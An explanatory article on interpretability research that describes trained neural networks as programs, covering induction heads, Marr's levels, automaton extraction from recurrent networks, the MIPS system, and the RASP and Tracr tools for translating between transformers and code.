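# Explaining Neural Networks as Programs and Algorithms

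## What does it mean to explain a neural network as a program?

A program explanation of a neural network is a description of what the network computes, written as executable code, an automaton (a set of states with rules for moving between them) or a precise step-by-step algorithm. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, look for such descriptions because nobody writes the procedure a network follows. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough, and the resulting procedure is spread across those numbers.

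Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that anyone with access to a network can account for every output by arithmetic. But the arithmetic doesn't help a human reader understand the principle behind the outputs. It is often easy to write a simple algorithm for the same task in terms that people understand. They ask when such an algorithm counts as a faithful interpretation of the particular network, and most research on program explanations is aimed at answering this question.

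### The parts of a network

A neural network is a function built from simple numerical steps. Its *weights*, also called parameters, are the numbers it learns during training, which stay fixed afterwards. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes anew for each input. The steps are grouped into *layers*. A typical layer multiplies the incoming activations by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A few such layers in a row form a multilayer perceptron, or *MLP*.

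A *recurrent network* processes a sequence one item at a time. It keeps a list of activations, called the hidden state, and at each step it uses the same weights to combine the hidden state with the next item into a new hidden state. Everything the network retains about the past has to fit into that state, so it is natural to look for an automaton inside the network. This limit also hurt recurrent translation systems, which got sharply worse as sentences grew longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents attention, which lets a model look back at specific parts of the input, as the remedy.

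*Transformers*, the networks behind today's large language models, rely on attention throughout. They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description that most later work uses. An embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Starting from this vector, a *residual stream* runs through the model at each position. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added. Layers pass information to each other through the stream, which does no processing of its own. The model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

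Two kinds of layer alternate along the stream. MLP layers transform the vector at each position separately. Attention layers move information between positions, and each consists of several *attention heads* working in parallel. For a head at position i, the vector at i yields a *query*, and the vector at each position j up to i yields a *key*. The dot product of query and key gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive proportions A(i, j) that add up to 1. The head then adds to the stream at position i

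output(i) = W_O · Σ_j A(i, j) · W_V · x(j),

where x(j) is the vector at position j and W_O and W_V are weight matrices. Elhage and colleagues stress that this formula separates two matters: A settles *where* information comes from, while W_O and W_V settle *what* the head copies and in what form. The separation makes it possible to write a head as two lines of code, one that selects positions and one that collects their contents.

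### Features, circuits, algorithms and interventions

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations, often as a direction in the space of possible activation vectors. One feature might be whether a noun is singular or plural. This definition is loose. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah (2022) considers calling any function of the input a feature, but finds this too broad because "car or cat" would then qualify as readily as "car". He leans towards defining features as the independent units into which a representation can be decomposed, and concedes that this is fuzzy.

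A *circuit* is a subgraph of a network's components and connections that is enough to produce a given behaviour. An *algorithm* is a finite set of exact steps that turns inputs into outputs, and a *program* is an algorithm written in a language that a computer can run.

An *intervention* changes a network's internal activations during a run to see how the output changes. Formally, Geiger and colleagues treat the network as a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from the others. The basic intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. Researchers need interventions because a pattern in the activations may track some property of the input without affecting the output.

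### One behaviour described three ways

Language models are good at continuing sequences that repeat. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model will favour "sat". In general, after A B … A, it predicts B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) measures this behaviour on repeated strings of random tokens, where knowing English cannot explain the model's success.

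Describing a model by its features means stating what it represents. At each position, the two properties that matter are the current token and the previous one. Where B first appears, the activations encode both that the current token is B and that the previous token was A.

The circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers. A *previous-token head* copies the identity of each token into the position after it. In a later layer, an *induction head* forms its query from the current token, A, and compares it with keys built from that copied information. The best match is the position just after an earlier A, which holds B. The head copies B and raises its logit. The induction head depends on what the previous-token head wrote to the residual stream, so the circuit needs at least two layers. Olsson and colleagues note that one-layer models do not form it.

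The program is short: find where the current token last occurred and output what followed it. In Python:

```python
def predict(tokens):
    current = tokens[-1]
    for i in range(len(tokens) - 2, -1, -1):
        if tokens[i] == current:
            return tokens[i + 1]
```

Olsson and colleagues argue that this kind of description fits because the heads implement a rule rather than store a table of which words tend to follow which. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) have since recovered such a program automatically. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, they trained a small transformer to copy strings in which no token repeats, then translated its weights into a dialect of RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer.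 One line of the resulting program stores, at each position, the token that came just before it. Another finds the position whose stored token equals the current token and retrieves the token at that position.

Writing the behaviour as code requires decisions that the English sentence leaves open. Suppose A has occurred twice, followed once by B and later by C. The Python function returns C, but the extracted program's matching rule scores both positions equally, so softmax would split the attention between B and C. No test on strings without repeats could tell the two programs apart. When a token has no earlier occurrence, the Python function returns nothing, whereas real induction heads often attend to the first token of the sequence, according to *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a post on the Alignment Forum. In large models, the heads may do more than the literal copying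 that the five lines describe. Olsson and colleagues propose that the heads also complete patterns whose elements are merely similar, such as the same word in another language, though they show this by example and do not prove it from the weights.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr's 1982 book *Vision* sorts such descriptions into three levels, a scheme that became standard in cognitive science. Marr illustrates them with a supermarket cash register. The *computation* level covers what the machine does and why. It adds, and addition is the right operation because shoppers expect, for instance, that the order of the goods will not affect the bill and that returning an item cancels its price. The *algorithm* level covers how the machine represents numbers, such as with Arabic digits, and the steps it performs on them, such as adding the rightmost digits, carrying, and moving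 left. The *implementation* level covers the physical device that carries out the steps. A cash register and a child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm. Marr also mentions a tic-tac-toe machine made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, which ran the algorithm that programmers commonly used on computers.

For the repeated sequence, the description at the level of computation is that text tends to repeat itself, so a system trained to predict the next token can improve its predictions by favoring what followed last time. The program and the features both belong to the level of algorithm, Marr's middle level, which covers the steps and the representation they operate on. The circuit, meaning the particular heads and layers that carry out those steps, belongs mainly to the level of implementation.

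Researchers disagree about whether circuits belong to the implementation level or the algorithmic level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) places them at the implementation level, using induction heads as its example. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) counts the search for circuits as "algorithmic interpretation", which it distinguishes from the "semantic interpretation" of features. The answer depends largely on how much a circuit diagram contains. A bare list of heads describes only implementation, but a diagram that also states each head's job, such as copying the previous token's identity, is most of the way to an algorithm. Marr's *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) listed four levels, and such a diagram fits the one for algorithms already committed to particular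 mechanisms. Ku and colleagues also grant that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation.

The distinction still matters in practice. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain that many studies find the components that affect a behaviour without explaining what steps those components perform. They cite work on factual recall in which researchers located MLP layers that carry factual information in a GPT model, but intervening on those layers did not reliably edit the facts. Vilas and colleagues suspect that a step-by-step account of how the model produces the fact would have described the layers' role more accurately.

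### The comparison with compiled software

Olah's 2022 note compares interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled program. A compiler turns readable source code into a binary, a long sequence of machine instructions without variable names or comments. Reverse engineers work back from the binary to something readable. In Olah's comparison, a network's weights correspond to the binary, its architecture to the processor that runs it, and its activations to the program's memory while it runs. A neuron or feature direction corresponds to a single variable in that memory.

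The comparison suggests a way to explain what a model does on more inputs than anyone could list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different ten-token inputs, and any test covers a tiny fraction of them. Programmers routinely understand software with just as many possible inputs, because an instruction refers to variables and applies to whatever values they hold. The length of the code depends on the number of distinct rules, not the number of possible inputs. The Python function above covers all 10^47 inputs, and inputs of a thousand tokens as well.

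Even realistic inputs vary in an enormous number of ways, because an arbitrary object could enter any natural photograph from any side. Olah once thought that only realistic inputs matter and that these are far fewer, but changed his mind for this reason. Researchers can avoid the problem by studying toy networks with few inputs, or by explaining behaviour only near one chosen input, but then they no longer address the general question.

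The program may not be short. The weights are a finite description of the network, but the largest language models in 2022 already had hundreds of billions of them, and Olah expects explaining a network to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated piece of software. It may be harder because most binaries come from source code that somebody wrote, so a readable version once existed, while a trained network has no source code and may have no compact program.

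Even when a network can be explained as a program, finding that program requires finding its variables. A statement such as `y = x + 5` means little to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. Reverse engineers have to work out which stretches of memory form a single variable, and interpretability researchers have to divide activations into parts that can be understood separately. Sometimes a single neuron is such a part, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Work on interpretable features looks for these variables, which is why Olah regards finding such features as arguably the central task of the field.

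### What a program explanation should achieve

Researchers judge a program explanation by several criteria, though seldom all of them at once. The most basic is *faithfulness*, the degree to which the explanation matches the network's outputs or internal steps. Geiger and colleagues warn that an interpretation without it is a "just-so" story. The explanation should also be *readable*, unlike the raw weights.

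Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, add that an explanation should be *executable*. Plain English descriptions are readable too, but they can be ambiguous, and nobody can run them. Code produces definite predictions that researchers can compare with the network's behaviour, and it can replace a component while the rest of the network runs as before. Hayes and colleagues hope this will lead to *editable* explanations, where changing a line of code changes the model's behaviour in a known way. Code is also *checkable*, because formal methods can prove that a program has some property, though such a proof applies to the network only as far as the program is faithful to it.

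Huang and colleagues put the most emphasis on *validity for all inputs of a kind*. Circuits that researchers find by studying one sentence template tend to be specific to that template and its length. In the copying task, a circuit would need a connection to every position where the relevant token might appear, and a longer string would require a new diagram. A program replaces those connections with a single operation that works at any length.

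These goals can conflict, as another example from the same study shows. Huang and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers of four heads each to name the most frequent character in a string. They prove that a transformer of this type can be translated exactly into their version of RASP if its normalisation steps, which rescale activations between layers, can be replaced by linear ones. The exact translation of this model has 16,201,616 lines, too many for anyone to read, because it creates a variable for each path that information can take through the layers, and the paths multiply with depth. The researchers then removed every part whose removal barely changed the model's predictions, which left three lines. In effect, these lines count how often each character occurs and use the counts as the scores for the answer.

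The three lines are readable but may not match the model on every input, because Huang and colleagues accept a program as faithful if it reproduces the model's predictions on at least 90 percent of sampled inputs. How much detail the shorter program omits also depends on the network. A one-layer model trained on the same task had an exact translation of 56 lines, which also shrank to three.

### Same output, different steps

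A program can match a network's outputs perfectly and still describe a different computation. Sorting shows how. *Bubble sort* goes through a list comparing neighbours, swaps any pair that is in the wrong order, and repeats until a pass needs no swaps. *Selection sort* finds the smallest number and swaps it into the first place, then finds the smallest of the rest and swaps it into the second place, and so on. Both sort every list correctly, so comparing outputs will never separate them. Their intermediate states differ, and so do their responses to an intervention:

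| | Bubble sort | Selection sort |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 10 15 4 9 | 10 15 4 9 |
| After the first pass | 10 4 9 15 | 4 15 10 9 |
| Output | 4 9 10 15 | 4 9 10 15 |
| Output if the first number is changed to 20 after the first pass | 4 9 15 20 | 20 9 10 15 |

Bubble sort recovers from the change because it keeps comparing every pair of neighbours. Selection sort never returns to a position it has filled, so the 20 stays at the front. Someone who claims that a network runs bubble sort is therefore predicting both its output and what will happen when its internal state changes.

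Cognitive scientists met this problem earlier, with rival computer models of the mind. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* explains that when two programs produce the same behaviour, only evidence about the states between input and output can favour one of them. For human minds, that evidence has to be indirect. Networks are easier to study because researchers can read and overwrite any activation exactly. Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction uses this access to test whether a network implements an algorithm. If it does, interventions on the algorithm's variables and on the matching parts of the network should have matching effects. The architecture sometimes offers a cruder clue. According to *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (2025), a network that implements bubble sort needs a number of layers that grows with the square of the list's length,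 so a shallow network that sorts long lists in one pass probably isn't running bubble sort.

Huang and colleagues extracted a program from a transformer trained to sort. The model writes the sorted list one number at a time. To choose the next number, an attention head favours the smallest number in the input that is larger than the one the model has just written. A further step sharpens that preference into a single choice, and when no larger number exists, the model ends the list. This is closer to selection sort than to bubble sort, but unlike both, the model swaps nothing and keeps its place only through the last number it wrote. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits, and the extracted steps suggest that this one may fail on repeated numbers. Taken literally, they would write a number that appears twice in the input only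 once, while bubble sort and selection sort would write it twice.

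## How are programs extracted from recurrent networks?

Most attempts to extract a program from a recurrent network have aimed for a finite automaton, the simplest kind of program that reads a sequence of any length.

### Automata inside networks

A *deterministic finite automaton*, or DFA, reads a string one symbol at a time and then accepts or rejects it. It consists of an alphabet, a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for each state and symbol. It accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after the last symbol. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) uses the example of the language (ab)*, which contains the empty string, ab, abab and so on. In the DFA for this language, only the start state is accepting. From there, a leads to a second state, and b leads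 from the second state back to the start. Every other transition leads to an error state that the DFA can't leave. The DFA therefore accepts ab and rejects aba and abb. Languages that some DFA recognises are called *regular*, and recognising one takes a fixed amount of memory, however long the string is.

A recurrent network that classifies strings works much like a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). Its hidden state corresponds to the automaton's state, and a classifier accepts or rejects the string based on the last hidden state. The hidden state is a vector of real numbers, so it could in principle take infinitely many values, but in practice it may take far fewer. Many recurrent networks pass their activations through the function tanh, which maps them to between −1 and 1, and large weights push them towards the two ends. In the limit, called *saturation*, every activation is at one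 end or the other, so a network with d activations has at most 2^d hidden states and is a DFA. Merrill and Tsilivis cite evidence that trained networks come close to this limit. They expect simple recurrent networks and GRUs, a common variant, to behave like finite automata, but not LSTMs, which are more complex and can learn to count without a fixed bound.

Early extraction methods divided the space of hidden vectors into regions, treated each region as a state and recorded which region followed which. A 1996 method split every dimension into equal intervals, so 50 dimensions with two intervals each give 2^50 regions. Others used k-means, a clustering algorithm that needs the number of clusters in advance. In both cases, the researcher chose how finely to divide the space before knowing whether the division was too coarse.

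### Extraction by queries and counterexamples

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use the network's classifications of strings to decide which states to separate. They build on L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns a DFA through two kinds of query. A *membership query* asks whether a string belongs to the language, and they answer it by running the network. An *equivalence query* asks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, asks for a counterexample.

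Suppose a network has learned (ab)*. Membership queries show that it accepts the empty string and rejects a and b. L* therefore gives the string a its own state, separate from that of the empty string. Two more queries show that the network rejects aa and accepts ab. These answers fit an automaton with an accepting start state and one rejecting state. From the start state, either letter leads to the rejecting state. From there, b leads back to the start and a changes nothing. This first proposal is wrong because it accepts bb.

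It is impossible to check a proposed automaton against the network on every possible string, so Weiss and colleagues compare it with a second, rough automaton, built by dividing the hidden vectors into regions. They explore the two in parallel. When the automata classify a string differently, the network's own classification shows which one is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the string becomes a counterexample for L*. If the rough automaton is wrong, the method splits one of its regions and restarts the comparison.

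All hidden vectors start in one region. In the example, this region contains the vectors for both the empty string and a, but the network accepts one string and rejects the other, so the region has to be split. A cautious split might leave the vectors for a and b together, and the comparison could then end without trying bb. To prevent this, Weiss and colleagues make the first split aggressive, cutting the space along the ten or so dimensions that differ most. Each later split adds only one region. Once b has its own region, the exploration reaches bb, which the network rejects.

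L* responds to this counterexample by testing how each string behaves when b follows it:

| String so far | Verdict if it ends here | Verdict if b follows |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject |
| a | reject | accept |
| b | reject | reject |

The three rows differ, so the new proposal has three states. The strings aa, ba and bb behave like b, and ab behaves like the empty string. The result is the correct automaton, with b standing for the error state.

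This language is one of the seven Tomita languages, a standard benchmark from 1982. Weiss and colleagues recovered the correct automaton for all seven in under two seconds each. They also trained 54 networks on random languages, and 36 of the extractions, each limited to 30 seconds, produced exactly the target language. One stopped far too early, with a two-state automaton. Dividing every dimension in advance did much worse. On some of the same networks, it did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

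The method also exposed networks that had not learned what their test scores suggested. One LSTM classified simple email addresses without error on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the extraction found that it accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign, while 400 seconds of random sampling found no such error. L* then proposed a 134-state automaton with close to chance accuracy before the run timed out. Another LSTM accepted aca11 in a language that requires the digits 1 to 5 in order. The automaton extracted from it agreed with the network on over 99.9 percent of sampled strings but had 118 states. An automaton that large is hard to read, but it suggests that the network's behaviour is complicated, because the method adds a state only when a concrete input requires one.

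### State merging and transformers

Merrill and Tsilivis avoid equivalence queries, which can take a lot of computation, and work from a fixed sample of strings. They first build a *prefix tree*, an automaton with a separate state for every beginning of every string in the sample. For abab, these are the empty string, a, ab, aba and abab. The tree covers only the sample. The method then merges two states if the network classifies both the same way and their hidden vectors point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 1 − κ. In the example, the empty string, ab and abab merge into one state, and a and aba into another. Merging creates loops, so the automaton now covers strings of any length. A standard minimisation step removes any remaining redundant states.

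The threshold κ matters. With κ = 0.5, the automaton for (ab)* accepted only the empty string, while κ = 0.01 gave the right language with many redundant states. Merrill and Tsilivis prove that if normalised hidden vectors lie within a distance ε of their saturated versions, two vectors that pass the similarity test belong to the same state whenever

√κ < √2 · (1/√d − ε).

Their networks had d = 100, so κ = 0.01 is safe if ε is below about 0.03.

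With 300 sample strings, the method found the correct automaton for six Tomita languages every time and for the seventh in three of five runs. It worked better on networks that had kept training after they reached perfect accuracy. For one language, it found the correct automaton from far fewer strings when the network had trained for 20 passes through the data rather than two, although neither network made errors on held-out strings. Longer training seems to merge redundant hidden states, perhaps because growing weights bring the network closer to saturation. Two networks with the same outputs can therefore differ in how closely their internal states resemble an automaton.

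Transformers have no state that they update symbol by symbol, so Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, train a recurrent network to reproduce a transformer's classifications and final summary vector, then run the query method on the recurrent network. The extracted automaton agreed with the transformer on every test string for four Tomita languages. It agreed on only about 76 percent for two others, which depend on counting symbols and which the transformer had failed to learn. The automaton may predict the transformer's classifications, but its steps come from the recurrent network. Zhang and colleagues describe the state transitions as a simulation, not a true picture of how the transformer works.

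### Does the automaton depend on the observer?

In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen argued in 1994 that an automaton extracted from a continuous system may be an illusion. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Nearby hidden vectors may not meet this condition. Kolen started a network of three tanh units from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, the points lay on both sides of the boundary between the network's two outputs, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the whole region in which the network's state moves. Vectors that start in the same region of such a space eventually separate, however finely the space is divided. The extracted machine then looks nondeterministic because a state can have several possible next states for the same input, even though the network is deterministic.

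Kolen also argues that the choice of regions affects how complex a system appears. In one example, an observer notes at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the right (r) or the left (l). The record consists of runs of r followed by runs of l of almost the same length. The records from wheels of all speeds form a language that no DFA can recognise, because matching the lengths takes unbounded memory. A machine could recognise it with a stack, on which it can pile up symbols and take them off again. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the record contains three matched runs, and a single stack is no longer enough. The wheels are the same in both cases, so the apparent complexity comes from the observer. Kolen grants that this is harmless for engineers who want only the automaton and will throw the network away.

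Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested Kolen's objection experimentally in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*. For each Tomita language, they trained ten networks with random initial hidden states and extracted 13 automata from each network, using 3 to 15 clusters. On average, 75 percent of the extractions were correct, ranging from 50 to 100 percent across languages. Many failures came from using too few clusters, which groups different states together and produces the false nondeterminism that Kolen described. With enough clusters, the initial hidden state made little difference. These results are reassuring for networks that have learned a regular language well, but they don't refute Kolen's objection in general. The extraction kept only the most frequent transition for each cluster and symbol, so it would have hidden any remaining nondeterminism.

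The query method gives a better answer because L* separates two states only when some continuation makes the network treat them differently. Kolen criticized earlier methods for ignoring this definition of a state. The regions are used only to find counterexamples. A different division might change how soon the search finds one, or whether it finds one at all, but it can't change the network's classifications, which the automaton has to match.

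Part of the objection still holds, because some networks have no correct finite automaton. Wiles, Blair and Bodén point out in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can learn languages that are not regular. Weiss and colleagues found such a case when they trained networks on balanced parentheses. Each automaton they extracted handled nesting one level deeper than the last, but the language allows nesting of any depth, so none of them could cover all of it.

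Even when the search ends, the network and the automaton may not be equivalent. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) prove that no algorithm can decide equivalence in general for a class of recurrent language models with unlimited numerical precision. Real networks have limited precision, but even then, estimating the largest gap between the two models on a finite set of strings is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

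### MIPS: from hidden states to Python

Even a correct automaton can be a poor explanation, because it lists every transition separately. To output the sum of the last two numbers, an automaton needs a different state for every number it may have to remember, while the rule fits on one line. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, replace the list of transitions with formulas. Their system, MIPS, trains a recurrent network on a task and converts it into a Python program automatically. The network has two parts, both MLPs:

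h_i = f(h_{i−1}, x_i) and y_i = g(h_i),

where x_i is the input at step i, h_i the hidden state and y_i the output.

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task. It varies the size of the hidden state and the width and depth of f and g, which gives about 75 million combinations, ranked by simplicity. It trains five networks at each size it tries, moving up the ranking until one of them makes no mistakes on a batch of 65,536 test examples. It then searches back down for a smaller network that also succeeds. The sizes it finds often make sense for the task. For example, the smallest network that could output the number seen k steps earlier had k + 1 hidden dimensions, enough to hold the current number and the k before it.

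The weights of even a minimal network tend to look random, because many sets of weights compute the same function. If f is linear, so that f(h, x) = Wh + Vx + b, one can replace h with Ah for any invertible matrix A without changing the outputs, as long as W becomes AWA⁻¹, V becomes AV, b becomes Ab, and g is adjusted to match. MIPS uses this freedom to put the weights into a normal form. It rescales the hidden states to make the later steps numerically stable, then chooses A so that the hidden dimensions interact as little as possible (the *Jordan normal form* of W). It then simplifies how the input enters, removes unnecessary constants, and rounds weights that lie within 0.01 of an integer. For the sum of the last five numbers, the unsimplified code contained lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. The simplified code stores the last five numbers in five variables and adds them.

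MIPS then turns the hidden vectors into discrete values. If the vectors represent integers, they lie on a lattice, a regular grid that may be stretched, slanted and shifted. Suppose a network with one hidden dimension produces the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3 and 1.5, and their greatest common divisor is 1.5. The values are therefore 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2, and MIPS can replace them with the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. The method works without a 3 because not every integer has to occur in the data. In several dimensions, MIPS applies the same idea to the areas or volumes of the grid's cells.

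The numbering is partly arbitrary, because 0, 1, 3 and 4 with an offset of 1.7 would fit equally well. Some generated programs look odd for similar reasons. The program that computes a running total starts at 884, subtracts each input and outputs 884 minus the result.

Hidden states that represent b bits form 2^b clusters. MIPS tries every way of assigning bit patterns to the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. In the network for adding two binary numbers, 10,000 hidden vectors fell into four tight clusters, enough to encode two bits. In the assignment MIPS chose, one bit is the output and the other is the carry.

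With discrete states, f and g become lookup tables, and what remains is *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits given input-output data. For addition, the new state depends only on how many of three bits are 1, namely the old carry and the two input bits:

| Number of 1s | New output bit | New carry bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

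The output bit is the exclusive or of the three bits (`^` in Python), and the carry is 1 if their sum exceeds 1. MIPS inserts such formulas into a template with a loop over the input. Condensed and with clearer names, the result is:

```python
def add(s, t):
    carry, result = 0, []
    for p, q in zip(s, t):
        out = carry ^ p ^ q
        carry = carry + p + q > 1
        result.append(out)
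    return result
```

This is the ripple-carry adder, which applies the column addition taught in school to binary digits, working from right to left. MIPS generated it without access to human-written code for the algorithm. Michaud and colleagues also used a verification tool to prove that the generated program adds any two ten-bit numbers correctly.

For tables of integers, MIPS first tries a linear formula with rounded coefficients. If that fails, it checks every formula of up to six symbols against 100 data points. These formulas are built from variables, constants and a few operations such as addition, absolute value and remainder.

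### Which tasks MIPS solved

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks with lists of bits or integers, and it produced a fully correct program for 32. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 that MIPS did not, and neither solved the other 19. The comparison dates from January 2024, so it is weak evidence about current language models. The conditions were also unequal, because GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts to infer the rule from an input list and an output list of ten elements, while the recurrent networks trained on batches of 4,096 examples for at least 10,000 steps. Michaud and colleagues present the result only as evidence that the two approaches complement each other. They also excluded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so MIPS's success rate of about one half applies only to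 tasks that the networks had learned.

They give two main reasons for the 30 failures. In some networks, noise or nonlinearity distorts the lattice, so a few entries in the lookup table are wrong and no exact formula fits. This happened on the task of computing the difference between the absolute values of two successive numbers. Other networks don't compute in discrete steps. Those trained to output the most frequent number so far stored information in continuous variables, which MIPS cannot represent. The Discrete Transformer, a later design, avoids this mismatch by making the network discrete during training.

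The published network sizes suggest that MIPS works best on linear networks. For 23 tasks, the smallest network had no nonlinear step in either f or g, and MIPS solved 21 of them. Of the other 39 tasks, it solved 11. A linear network with integer inputs automatically keeps its hidden states on a lattice, and linear formulas are easy to recover. Most of the networks MIPS can explain therefore do arithmetic by adding and subtracting.

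The six-symbol limit probably caused some of the failures on the nonlinear tasks. MIPS failed at addition in every base from 3 to 7, and the natural formula for a digit in base-3 addition, (carry + x + y) mod 3, takes seven symbols. MIPS also failed at the running maximum and running minimum. The formula for the larger of two numbers a and b, (a + b + |a − b|)/2, is even longer and needs division, which the search doesn't include.

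Formula length can't explain every case. MIPS found the program for a running total modulo 3, whose update is `(b+a)%3`, but failed for modulo 4 through 8, whose formulas differ only in the last digit. The modulo 3 network had one hidden dimension, while the others had between 2 and 67. Those networks apparently didn't store the total as one number, so the short formula had no single variable to update.

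## How can an ordinary transformer be translated into code?

Automata suit recurrent networks, but a transformer processes all positions of its input at once, layer by layer, so a program that describes it needs operations on whole sequences. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing language) for this purpose.

### RASP

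A RASP program starts with two sequences. `tokens` holds the input, and `indices` holds the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. An *elementwise* operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP layer does. A *select* operation compares two sequences and marks, for each position, the positions that meet some condition. This corresponds to an attention head's pattern. An *aggregate* operation then averages the values at the marked positions, which corresponds to how the head combines values from the positions it attends to.

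The following program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are x:

```
is_x  = 1 if tokens == "x" else 0
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac  = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the string xacx, it runs as follows:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | x | a | c | x |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions that `prevs` marks | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
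| `frac` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Weiss and colleagues use the same few lines to check whether brackets balance. At each position, the fraction of opening brackets so far minus the fraction of closing ones is negative if more brackets have closed than opened, and zero if the counts are equal.

RASP leaves out anything a transformer can't do. It has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Whether one position selects another can depend only on the values at those two positions. Because of these limits, a program shows how large a transformer needs to be. For example, the program that independently checks two kinds of brackets compiles to two layers with three heads in total.

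Such a program proves that a transformer could do the task this way, but a trained transformer may do it differently. Weiss and colleagues compared the attention patterns of trained models with those of their programs, and the similarity varied. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) points out that the patterns for reversing a string matched only in part. The match was closer for a model that counts, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does, but Weiss and colleagues had trained that model to copy the program's attention patterns as well as its outputs.

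### From code to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler first traces how the program's variables depend on each other and works out which values each can take. It then turns every elementwise operation into an MLP and every select-aggregate pair into an attention head, assigns these parts to layers, and fills in the weight matrices. Each variable gets directions in the residual stream that no other variable uses.

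The model compiled from the program above has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac`. The first MLP layer writes `is_x`, and the second attention layer reads it and writes `frac`. The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing and are included only because attention and MLP layers have to alternate.

Lindner and colleagues built the compiler mainly to test interpretability methods. Researchers can check a method's explanation of a compiled network against the source code, whereas an ordinary network has no known correct explanation to check against. Other researchers have since made more test networks of this kind. *TracrBench* uses language models to write the RASP programs, because writing them by hand is slow. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a set of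 86 programs whose compiled networks are meant to be more realistic than Tracr's. The makers of these networks compressed each one while training it to respond to interventions as the uncompressed version does.

A program that people write for a task can still differ from what training produces. The sorting program that Lindner and colleagues compile counts, for each number, how many others are smaller, then puts the number in that position in the output. The trained sorting model described earlier writes one number at a time, searching each time for the next larger one.

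### Learning to read the code back

A compiler can also produce training data for translating weights back into code. Researchers generate random RASP programs, compile them, and train a second network, often called a meta-model, to write the code from the weights. In *Inverse Tracr*, a Cambridge master's thesis, Baker (2023) predicted individual program tokens with up to 73 percent accuracy. Bau Lab's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* mentions similar work by Langosco, one of Baker's supervisors, and colleagues. They used meta-models to generate RASP code from compiled models and to detect trojans (hidden behaviours planted by an attacker) in image models.

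Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a meta-model on about 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines. The meta-model adapts the design of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, and takes each weight matrix as one word. On 1,000 new programs, it reproduced 26 percent exactly when it predicted each token from its own earlier output, and 30 percent when it was given the correct code up to that token. The code it wrote from its own output compiled in 91 percent of cases and computed the same function as the original in 73 percent. This is a much stronger result than Baker's 73 percent, because it counts whole programs rather than tokens.

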